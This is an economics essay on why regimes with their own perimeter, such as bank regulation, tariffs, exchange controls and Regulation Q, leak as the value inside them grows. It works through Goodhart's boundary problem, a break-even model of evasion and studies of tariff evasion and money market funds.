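# Why bounded economic regimes leak as the value inside them grows

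## What a bounded economic regime is and why it might leak

A bounded economic regime is a part of an economy with its own rules, its own currency or its own limit on who may take part. Examples include the banks under a national supervisor, the holders of an airline's frequent-flyer miles, the firms in a free-trade zone, and the residents of a country that restricts the purchase of foreign money. Governments and companies set up such regimes to protect depositors, for example, or to save scarce foreign currency, or to try out a reform in one city before the rest of the country. Somebody has to maintain the boundary of each regime, and people have often found ways across it.

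One explanation is that a regime leaks because the value inside it grows. While it holds little value, few people have much reason to get around its rules. Once it holds a lot, crossing its boundary pays well enough that some people do it for a living, and the regime starts to leak.

The same question arises for a sandbox economy. *Virtual Agent Economies* uses this term for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents (programs that act on behalf of a person or organisation) trade with one another. A technical sandbox, by contrast, isolates running software from the rest of a computer system, and in a regulatory sandbox a supervisor lets firms try new products on real customers for a limited time under lighter rules.

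### Terms

Consider a music festival whose organiser bans cash. Visitors buy tokens at a booth for $1 each, and stallholders inside the fence may accept only tokens. At the end of the day the organiser buys the tokens back from the stallholders for 80 cents each and keeps the other 20 cents as a fee.

The *perimeter* is the boundary that determines which people, firms or transactions fall under a regime's rules. At the festival, the fence and the token rule together form the perimeter, so a burger sold inside bears the fee but the same burger sold across the road does not. Many perimeters are not physical. Lawmakers can draw one around a type of institution (every firm with a banking licence) or a type of activity (everyone who takes deposits, whatever they call themselves). The choice matters because a firm can often change its label more easily than its business. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's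 *The Regulatory Perimeter Problem in Market-Based Finance*, the economist Gustavo Pessoa argues for more oversight based on activity. He writes that financial regulation still mostly follows categories of institution, while risk spreads through activities that banks, funds and dealers share.

The *wedge* is the gain per unit of value from being on the other side of the perimeter. For a stallholder who takes cash, it is 20 cents on the dollar. In finance, it may be a higher interest rate or a tax not paid. Exchange controls, which limit the buying of foreign money, also create a wedge. Tamirisa (1999) describes them as a tax on the foreign currency people need for purchases abroad.

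The *bypass cost* offsets the wedge. It is the cost of crossing or avoiding the perimeter, including set-up, running costs and expected penalties. The stallholder needs a second cash box and somebody to watch for inspectors, and risks losing the pitch. *Leakage* is activity that the regime's makers meant to contain but that takes place outside it or crosses its boundary without permission. It includes burgers sold for cash under the counter and sales from a van across the road to visitors who leave the gate for lunch.

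A *gateway* is an authorised crossing point, such as the token booth, where somebody counts, prices or limits the flows. *Convertibility* is the right or the practical ability to exchange a regime's currency for outside money. Stallholders have the right to exchange their tokens for 80 cents each. Visitors may have no right to a refund on leftover tokens, but they can probably sell them to other visitors in the queue for 90 cents each. The same gap between right and ability appears when residents go on converting a currency that their government has declared inconvertible.

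### Goodhart's boundary problem

The clearest account of why business crosses a perimeter comes from banking. Writing during the financial crisis, Goodhart (2008), in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, argued that the difficulty follows from regulation that works. (Charles Goodhart is a monetary economist at the London School of Economics.)

An effective rule stops a bank from doing something it would otherwise choose to do, such as lending more against the same amount of its owners' capital. This lowers the bank's return, so it can't offer savers as much interest or borrowers as good terms. A firm just outside the perimeter does not bear that cost and can make a better offer, so customers move. To keep these customers, banks set up affiliates outside the perimeter and move some of the business there. If a supervisor sees nobody trying to avoid a rule, the rule may not be having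 any effect.

Goodhart applied his criticism even to ideas he liked. One was "narrow banking", a proposal to limit the official safety net to banks that hold only safe and easily sold assets. Those assets earn little, so narrow banks could pay depositors little, and in ordinary times deposits would move to riskier competitors. Another was his own plan, drawn up with Avinash Persaud, to make banks hold more capital in booms. Regulation would then cost banks the most in a boom, when customers worry least about using firms outside it. He accepted that critics would always say such boundaries drive business away from banks, distort competition and raise the cost of borrowing, and he thought they were right up to a point.

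In a panic the flow reverses. Savers who left banks for an extra percentage point of interest now want the protection they gave up, so they move their money from unregulated firms back to banks. Those firms have to sell assets quickly, which pushes prices down and hurts everyone else who holds the same assets. The boundary therefore tends to make money drift out slowly in good years and rush back in bad ones. According to the IMF's *Finance Changed, Risks Didn’t* (2025), mutual funds, exchange-traded funds, stablecoins (privately issued digital tokens that promise a fixed value) and online platforms now operate outside the boundary and have taken over functions in payments and credit. They mimic bank deposits but lack deposit insurance and access to emergency central bank loans.

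Britain went through the whole cycle in the 1970s. Controls limited what the main banks could lend, so "fringe" banks outside the controls borrowed in the wholesale markets and financed much of a property boom. When property prices collapsed in late 1973, so did the fringe banks. The Bank of England organised a rescue, known as the Lifeboat, for the sounder ones. The state had found that it could not let these firms fail, so the Banking Act of 1979 extended supervision to all banks. Widening the perimeter like this is one way to end a leak, but it also creates a new area just outside the perimeter.

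Goodhart and Lastra (2010), in *Border problems*, describe two borders as "porous", one between regulated and less regulated firms and one between states. For example, a bank can follow its home country's rules and still book a loan through a subsidiary in a country with laxer ones. Allen and Lastra's later article, *Border Problems*, treats the border between states as an outgrowth of the border between regulated and less regulated firms, since a firm that escapes regulation because it is foreign is one kind of unregulated firm.

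That seems logically right, but the remedies differ. Parliament could pass a statute to bring the fringe banks under supervision, but a statute can't give a supervisor the power to inspect a bank in another country. The supervisor needs that country's help, or it has to police its own residents instead.

Allen and Lastra also propose a border between the physical world and cyberspace, which they again treat as part of the line between regulated and unregulated activity. One of their examples is the initial coin offerings of 2017, in which young companies raised large sums by selling digital tokens that resembled shares. Many of these sales avoided the disclosure rules for ordinary share issues. They also cite research by Braggion, Manconi and Zhu on China, where online lending between individuals may have helped home buyers exceed official limits on mortgage size. In both examples, the wedge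 had existed for years before technology created a new outside option that made it easy to exploit.

### A break-even model

Goodhart's argument explains why business wants to leave a regime, but not why more of it should leave as the regime grows. Someone with $1,000 inside and someone with $1 billion inside face the same percentage wedge, so if a 2% gain is worth having for one, it should be worth having for the other. The structure of the cost of leaving can make their choices differ.

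Suppose the burger seller can put a second van across the road, where she owes no 20% fee on sales but a pitch and a helper cost $500 a day. The van is worth bringing only if it sells more than $2,500 worth of burgers a day, because only then does she save more than $500 in fees. She therefore brings it to a large festival but not a small one, even though the fee and the fence are the same at both.

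The general version below is an original illustration with invented numbers, and none of the works named above contains it. Let *V* be the value that a channel moves across the perimeter in a year, *w* the wedge, *c* the running cost and *p* the expected penalty, the last three as a share of the value moved. Let *F* be the fixed cost of having the channel at all, per year. Crossing pays when

*V* × (*w* − *c* − *p*) > *F*

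and the break-even volume is therefore *F* / (*w* − *c* − *p*), provided that the margin in the brackets is positive.

Suppose the wedge is 2%, the running cost is 0.5%, the penalty is zero and the set-up cost is $1 million a year. The margin is then 1.5%, and the channel breaks even when about $67 million a year moves through it. At $50 million, it earns $750,000 before the set-up cost and loses $250,000 after it. At $1 billion, it makes a profit of $14 million. The table varies the wedge and the penalty and holds the other costs fixed.

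| Wedge | Running cost | Expected penalty | Margin | Break-even volume per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 0% | 1.5% | $67 million |
| 2% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.5% | $200 million |
| 2% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0% | none |
| 3% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1% | $100 million |

An expected penalty of 1.5% closes the channel at any size, while a penalty of 1% only raises the size at which it opens. A perimeter measure that leaves any margin therefore delays the leak until volumes grow, but one that removes the margin works at every volume unless the wedge widens. In the last row, the wedge is one percentage point wider and the 1.5% penalty no longer closes the channel.

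Growth in value alone therefore causes leakage only if part of the bypass cost is fixed, enforcement does not grow with value, or growth widens the wedge. The historical cases can be read as tests of these conditions, each of which has a complication.

If the fixed cost *F* of setting up a channel is zero, crossing is profitable from the first dollar or never, and doubling the regime's size doubles its leakage without changing the share that leaks. If *F* is positive, crossing is profitable only when enough volume goes through a single channel, and the total value inside the regime can grow without raising that volume. A regime that grows by admitting a million small members, for example, may have no member large enough to pay for a channel. A broker can remove this protection by paying the set-up cost once and charging each member a small fee. Set-up costs also often fall over time, as lawyers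 standardise a contract or engineers standardise a piece of software. If these costs fall while value rises, leakage will increase alongside growth even if growth didn't cause it.

Enforcement can weaken as illicit transfers grow. Suppose these transfers total $1 billion a year across all channels. Inspectors have the staff to check $30 million of them, recognise every one they check, and impose a fine of half its value. The chance of a check is 3%, so the expected penalty is 1.5% of the value transferred, which is just enough to close the channel in the example. If the flows double but the number of inspectors stays the same, the expected penalty falls to 0.75%, and a channel becomes profitable again at about $133 million a year. Growth could also strengthen enforcement, since a channel that moves $500 million is harder to hide than one that moves $5 million. Which effect is stronger depends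 on how the inspectors find their targets.

A government can hire more inspectors, but the extra checks also burden honest traffic. *Collateral Damage*, a study of exchange controls and trade, describes how countries trying to stop evasion inspect more at the border and require more documents, which makes lawful trade more expensive. It estimates that when controls on trade payments tighten by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much countries differ), trade falls as much as it would if tariffs rose by about 14 percentage points. For controls on foreign exchange transactions, the figure is 11 points. These estimates don't show how much evasion the controls prevented. Still, they suggest why enforcement may lag behind the growing value inside a regime even when the government takes its rules seriously, because at some point extra checks do more harm than the evasion they prevent.

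Technical barriers can also raise the bypass cost. Allen and Lastra, drawing on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, note that the architecture of an online space can make some actions possible and others impossible. A penalty makes crossing expensive on average, while a technical barrier removes the channel altogether if it has no gaps. That condition is demanding, and it matters a good deal for markets that consist of software.

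Growth can widen or narrow the wedge between the terms available inside a regime and those outside it, and arithmetic alone doesn't favour either direction. The wedge widens when the regime holds some price or quantity fixed while demand shifts. For example, a ceiling on interest rates costs savers little when market rates are just above it and a great deal when they are far above. The wedge narrows if a larger market inside offers more trading partners and better prices, because members then have less to gain from leaving.

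### Amount, share and wedge

When people say a regime is leaking more, they may mean that the amount outside, the share outside, or the wedge has grown. These measures can move in different directions. Suppose a regime holds $100 billion and another $5 billion has escaped. Ten years later it holds $400 billion and $12 billion is outside. The amount outside has more than doubled, but the share has fallen from just under 5% to about 3%. The share is more useful for testing the claim that regimes fail as they grow, because the amount of almost everything rises in a growing economy.

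The wedge, or the gap in returns between the two sides, is the easiest measure to misread, because a wide one can mean that the perimeter is working. A wide wedge can last only if crossing is difficult, because otherwise people would move until the two sides offered the same return. A wide wedge with little activity outside thus suggests that the perimeter holds, though it leaves those inside somewhat worse off. A narrow wedge with a lot of activity outside suggests that the perimeter has largely failed. A narrow wedge with little activity outside may just mean that the rule doesn't constrain anyone.

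Measuring the amount or share of activity outside a regime also requires telling outside from inside, which is difficult. In a VoxEU column about their 2024 study, Acharya and colleagues argue that activities change form across banks and other lenders in ways that loosen regulatory constraints while still using the banks' advantage in cheap deposits. They reject the views that the two sectors are separate and that business simply moves from one to the other. If they are right, some of the activity that statisticians count as outside still depends on funding from inside, so a rising outside share doesn't show how much activity has left the regime entirely.

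Leakage does not by itself show that a regime has failed at its purpose. In *Macroprudential Policy with Leakages*, Bengui and Bianchi (2022) model a regulator who taxes debt to make crises rarer but cannot enforce the tax on some borrowers. The taxed borrowers take less risk, which makes the economy safer, and the untaxed borrowers respond by taking more. This weakens the tax, but in their calculations the welfare gains and the reduction in crises remain largely intact on average, even when leakage is significant. The result comes from a model of one kind of policy, and I would not extend it to currency controls or customs duties. It is enough to show that a regime can leak and still work, as people generally accept about income tax.

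### Leaks that the authorities permitted

On a rival view, this arithmetic is correct but explains little, because many famous leaks happened with the authorities' permission. Officials knew about the channel and could have closed it, but chose not to, perhaps because it brought business to their city or relieved pressure from a rule they could not openly repeal. In the model's terms, their decision was enough to make *p* zero, whether or not the value had grown.

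The reading has some support in recent finance. The General Manager of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, said in March 2026 that the reforms after the 2008 crisis focused mainly on banks, and that the rules for other financial firms had tightened much less. Lawmakers chose where to divide banks from those other firms. Common explanations for the light regulation of money markets before the crisis also point to choices: officials trusted markets to regulate themselves, the industry threatened to move abroad, and governments wanted their own large banks to do well.

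Permission and evasion can look the same in the figures, since both show value outside the regime and few penalties, but timing can help distinguish them. If growth drives leakage, the outflow should rise with the value at stake and continue when the authorities try to stop it. If permission drives it, the outflow should begin after a ruling or a known decision not to enforce the rules, and shrink once the authorities reverse that decision.

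The two can also reinforce each other. As a small channel for evasion grows, it gains customers, employees and lobbyists, and closing it becomes a political decision with identifiable losers. In that case growth does weaken the perimeter, by changing what the government is willing to enforce. Counting inspectors would not reveal this change.

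## Smuggling and black-market exchange rates

Smuggling is the simplest case for the break-even model because the government publishes the wedge as a rate of duty. Rates also differ across thousands of products that pass through the same ports and inspectors, so economists can compare large wedges with small ones while much else stays equal. However, smuggling is hard to measure because smugglers try to conceal it.

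### Mirror statistics

Traders declare most shipments to customs twice, on departure and on arrival. Someone evading an import duty needs to lie only on arrival. Mirror statistics compare the two sets of records, product by product, and economists call the shortfall on the importing side the evasion gap. Fisman (2009), in *Measuring Tariff Evasion and Smuggling*, traces the idea to the economist Jagdish Bhagwati, who suggested in 1964 that importers' false invoices might explain why trading partners' records disagree.

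A gap between export and import figures can also have innocent causes. Clerks make mistakes, and import figures usually include freight and insurance while export figures don't. The size of a gap therefore proves little. A gap that widens as the tax rate rises is a more specific sign of evasion, because there is no obvious reason for clerical errors or freight charges to rise with the tax rate.

China reported $112 billion more in exports to the United States in 2025 than American authorities recorded as arriving. According to Bloomberg's *The $112 Billion Gap Clouding US-China Decoupling* (2026), the gap was a record and suggests that as much as a quarter of China's shipments may have escaped tariffs, with fraud as one of several possible reasons. Fortune (2026) took it as a sign that evasion exceeds even the tens of billions of dollars outlined by the Trump administration. Evasion may be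 that large, but a single national total can't separate fraud from the other causes. It can also miss fraud, because if a Chinese exporter sends goods through a third country and declares that country as the destination, they never enter the comparison.

### Hong Kong's exports to China in 1998

Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, looked for the link with tax rates in China's imports from Hong Kong. They chose 1998 because China kept one tariff schedule for the whole year. For each of 1,663 products they took the tax rate (the tariff plus value-added tax) and estimated

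ln(exports recorded by Hong Kong) − ln(imports recorded by China) = *α* + *β* × tax rate

The estimate of *β* was 2.93. One percentage point more tax thus went with a gap about 3% larger.

The main threat to this result is Hong Kong's role as a port for other countries' goods. China tried to record those goods under their true origin but sometimes counted them as Hong Kong's own. On average, it recorded more imports from Hong Kong than Hong Kong recorded in direct exports to China. Fisman and Wei argue that these errors should not vary with the tax rate, since importers paid the same tax whatever origin they declared. They also dropped products for which Hong Kong's own goods made up less than 1% of its exports to China, and the estimate hardly changed when they tried other cut-offs.

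Two further checks support the view that the gap reflects evasion. China cut taxes on these products by an average of 5.6 percentage points between 1997 and 1998, and the gap tended to shrink more for products whose taxes fell more. The estimates also imply that the tax rate had no effect on the gap for products whose importers all had a tariff exemption and so had little to gain by lying.

Much of the cheating consisted of mislabelling highly taxed products as similar ones with a lower tax. In 1996, for example, the highest and lowest tax rates within narrow furniture categories differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the evasion gap was 64% higher for the products with the highest rates. When China made the furniture rates uniform in 1997, importers no longer gained by switching labels, and the 64% difference shrank to about 3%.

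Evasion also responded unevenly to the tax rate. It barely changed at low rates, rose markedly above the median rate of 34%, and responded less again at the highest rates. Fisman and Wei note that a fixed cost of evasion would produce such a threshold, as in the break-even model. A constant chance of detection would also produce one, because the gain from evasion would then grow faster than the risk as the tax rises.

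### The rate that raises the most revenue

If *β* is about 3 and the true volume of trade stays fixed, recorded imports fall in proportion to exp(−3*t*) as the tax rate *t* rises. Revenue is the rate times recorded imports, so it is proportional to

*R*(*t*) = *t* × exp(−3*t*)

The slope of the revenue formula is exp(−3*t*) × (1 − 3*t*), which is positive below *t* = 1/3 and negative above it. Revenue therefore peaks at a tax rate of 33.3%. The table applies the formula to $100 of true imports, assuming importers declare everything when the tax is zero.

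| Tax rate | Recorded imports | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $74 | $7.41 |
| 20% | $55 | $10.98 |
| 33.3% | $37 | $12.26 |
| 36% | $34 | $12.23 |
| 50% | $22 | $11.16 |
| 70% | $12 | $8.57 |

China's average rate was 36%, and Fisman and Wei concluded that raising it would reduce revenue. That follows from the formula, but the curve is so flat near its peak that the loss at 36% is only 3 cents. The serious losses come from products with much higher rates. The formula also leaves out honest importers who buy less when the tax rises, and including them would put the peak below one third. It also assumes a constant response to the tax, although the response Fisman and Wei measured was uneven.

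A government might still have reasons to set rates past the peak. Fisman suggests that China may have wanted to protect young industries such as cars and computers, or to discourage luxuries. He also suggests that corrupt officials may have kept rates high because importers would then pay them to look away. In that case, the officials who guard the perimeter benefit from a wide wedge, and the authorities permit part of the leak.

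### Products and institutions

How easily traders can bypass a tariff depends partly on the product. A customs officer can look up the price of a tonne of copper but may not know what a particular machine is worth. Javorcik and Narciso (2008), in *Differentiated Products and Evasion of Import Tariffs*, applied the mirror method to trade between Germany and ten Eastern European countries. They found that the link between tariffs and gaps in reported trade was stronger for differentiated products, whose value is easier to misstate, than for standard ones.

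How strongly evasion responds to tariffs also depends on the country. Jean and Mitaritonna's 2010 study for the French research centre CEPII, *Determinants and Pervasiveness of the Evasion of Customs Duties*, covered 75 importing countries in 2004 and found a weaker response where institutions, especially the rule of law, were stronger. In poor countries a *β* of 1 was common, and 2 was plausible. Since revenue peaks at a tariff of 1/*β*, a *β* of 1 puts the peak at 100%, so the one-third figure from China does not apply generally. With a *β* of 1, a 50% duty brings in only 30% of the true value of imports because of evasion, and halving the duty reduces this only to 19%.

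A study of antiques shows that enforcement matters when a ban creates the price gap. Most countries restrict the export of antiques, but the United States charges no tariff on them and can seize goods that an importer misdeclares, so the incentive to lie is the exporter's. In *The Smuggling of Art, and the Art of Smuggling*, Fisman and Wei (2009) found that more antiques reached the United States without a matching export record when the exporting country was more corrupt. They found no such pattern for toys, although poor record-keeping would have affected both goods. Toys also enter tariff-free, but exporters have no comparable reason to hide them.

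Data from more countries suggest that the tariff effect is widespread but varies in size. Davies and Studnicka (2022), in *Tariff Evasion, the Trade Gap, and Structural Trade*, used records from 164 exporting and 172 importing countries between 2002 and 2019. (Studnicka published a journal article under the same title in 2025.) Higher tariffs again went with lower recorded imports relative to exports, and a stronger rule of law in the importing country went with less evasion. They estimate that a 1% rise in the tariff measure goes with a 0.02% fall in recorded imports relative to exports. This isn't directly comparable with the 3% from Hong Kong, which is the effect of a one-percentage-point rise in tax. If their tariff measure is in percentage points, raising a tariff from 10% to 20% would widen the gap by roughly 1.4%, whereas the Hong Kong estimate implies that it would widen by about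 a third.

One likely reason for the difference is that European exporters account for more than half of the wider sample, and much of their trade crosses borders with low tariffs or none. The expected effect is statistically clear in four of eleven product groups (agriculture, minerals, wood and machinery), while textiles and vehicles show the opposite, although Davies and Studnicka call their result robust across sectors.

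### Tighter inspection in the Philippines

These studies mostly measure how smugglers respond to the wedge. Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, examined what happened when a government raised the bypass cost. The Philippines hired private firms to inspect imports from nine Asian economies before the goods left port. Shipments declared at under $5,000 were exempt, so some importers split large orders or understated their value. In 1990, the government lowered the limit without warning, first to $2,500 and then to $500.

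Small shipments, declared at between $500 and $5,000, fell as expected, from 5.1% to 3.7% of imports from the nine economies. Their share of imports from other countries, which the inspections did not cover, stayed at 1.9%. But importers could also use the country's export processing zones, where licensed manufacturers could bring in materials free of duty and without this inspection. Local informants told Yang that some of the goods ended up on the domestic market. The zones' share of imports from the nine economies rose from 4.9% to 9.1%, while their share of imports from other countries rose from 5.2% to 5.7%.

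Yang estimated by regression that the shift to the zones amounted to 2.7% of imports from the inspected economies. He could not reject the hypothesis that total duty avoidance had stayed the same. Some of the avoidance may have become legal, since a manufacturer that moved into a zone no longer owed the duty, but that made little difference to the treasury.

Splitting shipments took little preparation but added packaging and paperwork to every batch. Using a zone required a licensed business, or a partner who had one, but after that each shipment was cheap. Yang's model therefore has a break-even point too: an importer switches to the zone once the total duty it would otherwise owe (the tariff rate times the value of imports) passes a threshold. The data fit this prediction, as the shift was larger for products with higher tariffs and for those with larger import volumes.

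This study comes closest of the smuggling studies here to testing the effect of size alone, and it supports the condition that part of the bypass cost be fixed. However, it compares large and small product lines in one country over only 28 months. None of these studies follows a customs regime for decades while its trade grows and its tax rates stay the same. They give good evidence that a wider wedge tends to increase evasion, but they don't show whether growth alone raises the share that escapes.

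Intermediaries complicate any such test because they can spread a fixed cost over many small importers. Fisman reports that a much larger share of China's imports came through Hong Kong when tariffs on them were high, although the route carried no tax advantage. He estimates that evasion may account for up to a quarter of the trade that went through Hong Kong to China.

### The black-market premium

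Exchange controls create a gap between the official and black-market prices of foreign currency, and no official schedule lists that gap. Suppose a central bank sets the price of a dollar at 100 pesos and sells dollars only to approved importers. Everyone else has to buy from private sellers at 150 pesos. The black-market premium is then 50%.

The black-market premium on dollars settles where illegal supply meets illegal demand. Buyers include importers without a permit, people who want to travel, and savers who fear that the peso will lose value. Sellers include tourists, families with relatives abroad, and exporters who declare only part of their earnings. Dealers add a margin for the risk of arrest. If the central bank prints pesos quickly while keeping the official exchange rate fixed, or sells fewer dollars at that rate, more buyers turn to the black market and the premium rises.

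The premium is in effect the price of crossing the perimeter. The buyer pays 50 pesos above the official price to make a conversion that the state has refused him. A buyer who is only just willing to pay values the crossing at 50 pesos, and a seller who is only just willing to sell needs the full 50 to cover his cost and risk. The premium therefore depends on both how much people want to leave and how hard it is to leave, so it can't be used on its own to measure either one.

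A rise in the premium doesn't show whether leakage has grown or shrunk. If the premium doubles to 100%, a rumour of devaluation could have brought more buyers to the street, increasing the number of dollars traded and therefore leakage. The police could also have arrested half the dealers, which would reduce both. Distinguishing these cases requires data on the volume of trade, which dealers don't publish. A low premium is just as hard to interpret. If the police fine buyers instead of dealers, demand falls, and the premium can drop while enforcement tightens.

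The premium can also distort mirror statistics. Suppose an importer with a permit owes a 20% duty and overstates an invoice by $20. He buys the extra dollars for 2,000 pesos, pays 400 pesos in duty on them, and sells them on the street for 3,000, making a profit of 600 pesos. Leaving aside penalties and other costs, overstating is profitable whenever the premium exceeds the tariff. It raises recorded imports, while tariff evasion lowers them, so in a country with both high tariffs and strict exchange controls, a small gap in the mirror statistics could hide a good deal of both practices.

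In early December 2023, the official price of a dollar in Argentina was about 366 pesos, while street dealers charged roughly 1,000, a premium of about 170%. On 12 December a new government announced an official price of 800. The street price was still near 1,000 at the end of the month, so the premium had fallen to about 25%. Most exchange controls remained in force. The premium fell mainly because the government raised the official price, so the fall alone doesn't measure how many dollars Argentines were still buying illegally.

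## Regulation Q and the rise of money market funds

For half a century, American regulators held down the interest that banks paid savers, much as exchange controls like Argentina's hold the official price of foreign money below what many buyers would pay. The Banking Act of 1933 banned interest on demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, and told the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to cap interest on savings accounts and fixed-term deposits. The Fed did this through Regulation Q. According to Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025), an influential theory of the time blamed the Depression partly on banks that had competed too hard for deposits in the 1920s and then bought risky assets to cover the cost.

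### A ceiling above the market

For about thirty years, the ceilings made little difference because market rates stayed below them. The table compares the ceilings with the rate on Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government.

| Date | Treasury bill rate | Ceiling on bank savings accounts | Yearly loss on $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | under 0.25% | 2.5% | none |
| 1955 | 1.75% | 2.5% | none |
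| 1966 | nearly 5% | 4% | nearly $100 |
| End of March 1980 | 16.5% | 5.25% | $1,125 |

The figures for 1936 and 1955 and the 1966 bill rate come from Federal Reserve History. The 1966 ceiling comes from Cook's *Regulation Q and the Behavior of Savings and Small Time Deposits* (Richmond Fed, 1978). The 1980 bill rate comes from Schreft's *Credit Controls*, and the 1980 ceiling from Koch's *Deposit Interest Rate Ceilings as Credit Supply Shifters* (2014).

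Treasury bills paid more than 12% throughout March and early April 1980. At 12%, $10,000 earns $1,200 in a year, which is $675 more than the $525 it would have earned in a bank at the 5.25% ceiling. But the smallest amount the Treasury sold was $10,000, so a saver with $2,000 could not buy a bill, no matter how large the gap between the two rates.

Rising rates first caused serious trouble in 1966. The Fed had just raised the ceiling on some bank deposits, and large banks used the new maximum to draw money away from thrifts, the savings banks and savings and loan associations that lent mainly for house purchases. Thrifts were not yet subject to the ceilings, but they earned low fixed rates on old mortgages and could not afford to match the banks, so mortgage credit became scarce. Congress responded by extending the ceilings to thrifts, while allowing them to pay slightly more than banks.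 This limited competition between banks and thrifts but, as Cook notes, did not stop savers from leaving both for the open market.

Large depositors could avoid the ceilings in other ways, such as holding dollar accounts at banks abroad. Banks tried to keep smaller customers by offering toasters, umbrellas and cheap cheque services, which did not count as interest under the ceilings. When too many savers left, banks had less to lend. Using about two million quarterly observations of individual banks, Koch found that lending grew more slowly the further market rates rose above the ceiling.

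### How a money market fund worked

A money market fund pooled small savings to buy assets that only large investors could buy on their own. A saver with $2,000 bought 2,000 shares at $1 each. The fund combined this money with other savers' money and bought Treasury bills, large bank certificates of deposit, and commercial paper (short-term debt issued by companies). It then paid the interest, less its expenses, to the shareholders. Many funds had minimum investments of $2,500 or less, and some required only $1,000.

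Money market funds used accounting methods to keep their share price at $1. Some rounded the value of a share to the nearest cent, which hid small changes in the value of their assets. Others valued their investments at their purchase price and recognised any change in value gradually. From 1974, some funds also let customers write cheques, which the fund paid by redeeming shares. An account with one of these funds looked much like a bank account that paid market interest.

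Money market funds offered much the same service as bank deposits but had a different legal form. The lawyer Lybecker (1981) pointed out that Regulation Q applied to a "deposit", while a fund sold shares in an investment company. When a savings bank complained that fund customers could write cheques, the Justice Department replied in 1979 that the cheques were a formality. The customers were still shareholders, who bore any losses and would not rank as creditors if the fund failed.

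Some of the money soon returned to the banking system because the funds bought certificates of deposit from large banks. They bought few from small banks and thrifts, so those institutions did not get back the deposits they had lost.

### Interest rates or the size of deposits

Federal Reserve History's *Money Market Mutual Funds* (2025) dates the first fund to 1972 and counts 36 funds in 1975, 90 in 1980 and 649 in 1990. Their assets grew unevenly. The funds held $2.4 billion at the end of 1974, according to ICI, their trade association, and $7.9 billion in August 1978, according to Cook. In January 1980, Fed governor Partee (1980) told a Senate committee that assets were approaching $50 billion. Fed chairman Volcker (1981) testified in June 1981 that assets had doubled from $60 billion to $120 billion since Congress passed a major banking act in March 1980.

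The funds do not appear to have grown even roughly in step with deposits, but they should have if the growing size of deposits had caused this flight. Cook's survey figures allow a rough check. Small deposits at banks and savings and loan associations rose by more than 70% between 1973 and the spring of 1978, from about $440 billion to $755 billion. That summer, the funds' assets equalled only about 1% of that total, and about half of the money had arrived since January. By late 1980, small deposits had grown by roughly another quarter, while the funds' assets had grown nearly tenfold.

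The gap between market interest rates and the Regulation Q ceiling explains this pattern better than size does. Cook measured the gap using Treasury bill rates and compared it with the growth of small deposits from 1968 to 1978. When bills paid more than the ceiling, deposit growth slowed sharply. When bill rates fell to or below the ceiling in 1976 and 1977, money poured back into banks and thrifts. Size alone cannot explain that return, because banks and thrifts already held more than ever.

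The size of an individual saver's balance did affect whether they left. Even when bills paid up to three percentage points more than deposits, total small deposits shrank in only one quarter. Cook suggests that large savers followed interest rates, while small savers stayed because they had little access to the market. This fits a fixed cost of leaving, which the funds reduced by spreading it across thousands of customers, using computers to track many small accounts. Lybecker counts this computing power among the origins of the funds, so the cost of leaving probably fell partly for reasons unrelated to the size of deposits.

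Inflation is the main alternative to size as an explanation for the funds' growth. Lenders demand higher interest when they expect prices to rise, so market rates climbed while the ceilings stayed low. Volcker attributed the funds' growth to high short-term rates and the rules that prevented banks from matching them. Regulation Q is therefore good evidence that leakage increases with the gap between market rates and the ceilings, but weak evidence that it increases with the size of the regime.

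The ceilings may have contributed to the inflation. Drechsler, Savov and Schnabl (2021), in *The Financial Origins of the Rise and Fall of American Inflation*, argue that people had more reason to spend when their savings lost value, and that their spending pushed prices up further. In the 1970s, Congress let banks and thrifts in some north-eastern states offer NOW accounts, which paid interest and allowed cheque-like payments. Annual inflation in cities there fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to cities elsewhere. If this is right, the regime helped widen the gap between deposit rates and market rates, though its growth was still not the cause. Their largest estimate is harder to accept, because it would mean that deregulation caused nearly all of the fall in inflation under Volcker, and that his steep interest rate rises and the recession that followed caused very little of it.

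### Attempts to close the gap

The Fed tried to slow the funds' growth on 14 March 1980, as part of President Carter's programme against inflation. A fund had to deposit 15% of any later growth in its assets with the Fed, without interest. If the market paid 15%, a new fund that took in $100 had to leave $15 with the Fed and could earn $12.75 on the other $85, so its return fell by 2.25 percentage points. According to Schreft, people expected a drop of about 2 points. But 12.75% was still far more than the 5.25% on a savings account. In the break-even model, the rule raised the running cost by about 2 points when the wedge was about 10, so most of the margin remained.

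If established funds accepted new money, the idle deposit would also reduce their existing shareholders' return. Many funds stopped opening accounts, and some managers set up near-copies of their funds, known as clones, so that only new investors bore the cost. By late April, about 15 of some 96 funds were clones, and they held $329 million in total. For a while the clones paid more than the originals (17% against 15.3% in mid-April) because they had bought their assets after market rates jumped.

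Fund assets fell by more than $1 billion in the first four weeks but soon recovered. The Fed halved the requirement in May and ended it in July. By then, the special deposits came to only 0.72% of fund assets. At an interest rate of 10%, that would cost investors about 7 cents a year per $100. Schreft concludes that the measure failed to slow the movement of savings out of thrifts and small banks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment funds, then made it easier for clones to sell their holdings to the parent funds, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Calling back those money-market 'clone' funds*.

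In June 1981, Volcker asked Congress for a narrower and permanent rule. Banks had to keep reserves that earned no interest at the Fed against accounts that customers used for payments, and he wanted the same requirement for fund shares that worked like those accounts. He expected managers to respond by offering one fund with cheques and reserves and another with neither, citing the clones as evidence that they could do this easily. Managers had used separate funds to contain the 1980 rule, and his plan would have used the same method to separate payment accounts from savings.

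Volcker opposed putting money market funds under all the restrictions on banks, including interest ceilings. He argued that savers would still have a strong reason to look for a way out, and that the subcommittee would soon have to hold new hearings about new intermediaries or instruments. He made this prediction 27 years before Goodhart's article on the boundary problem, which uses much the same reasoning. The prediction remained untested because Congress did not impose the restrictions. Volcker accepted that his own narrower plan might also need extending, since other institutions could start to offer similar accounts.

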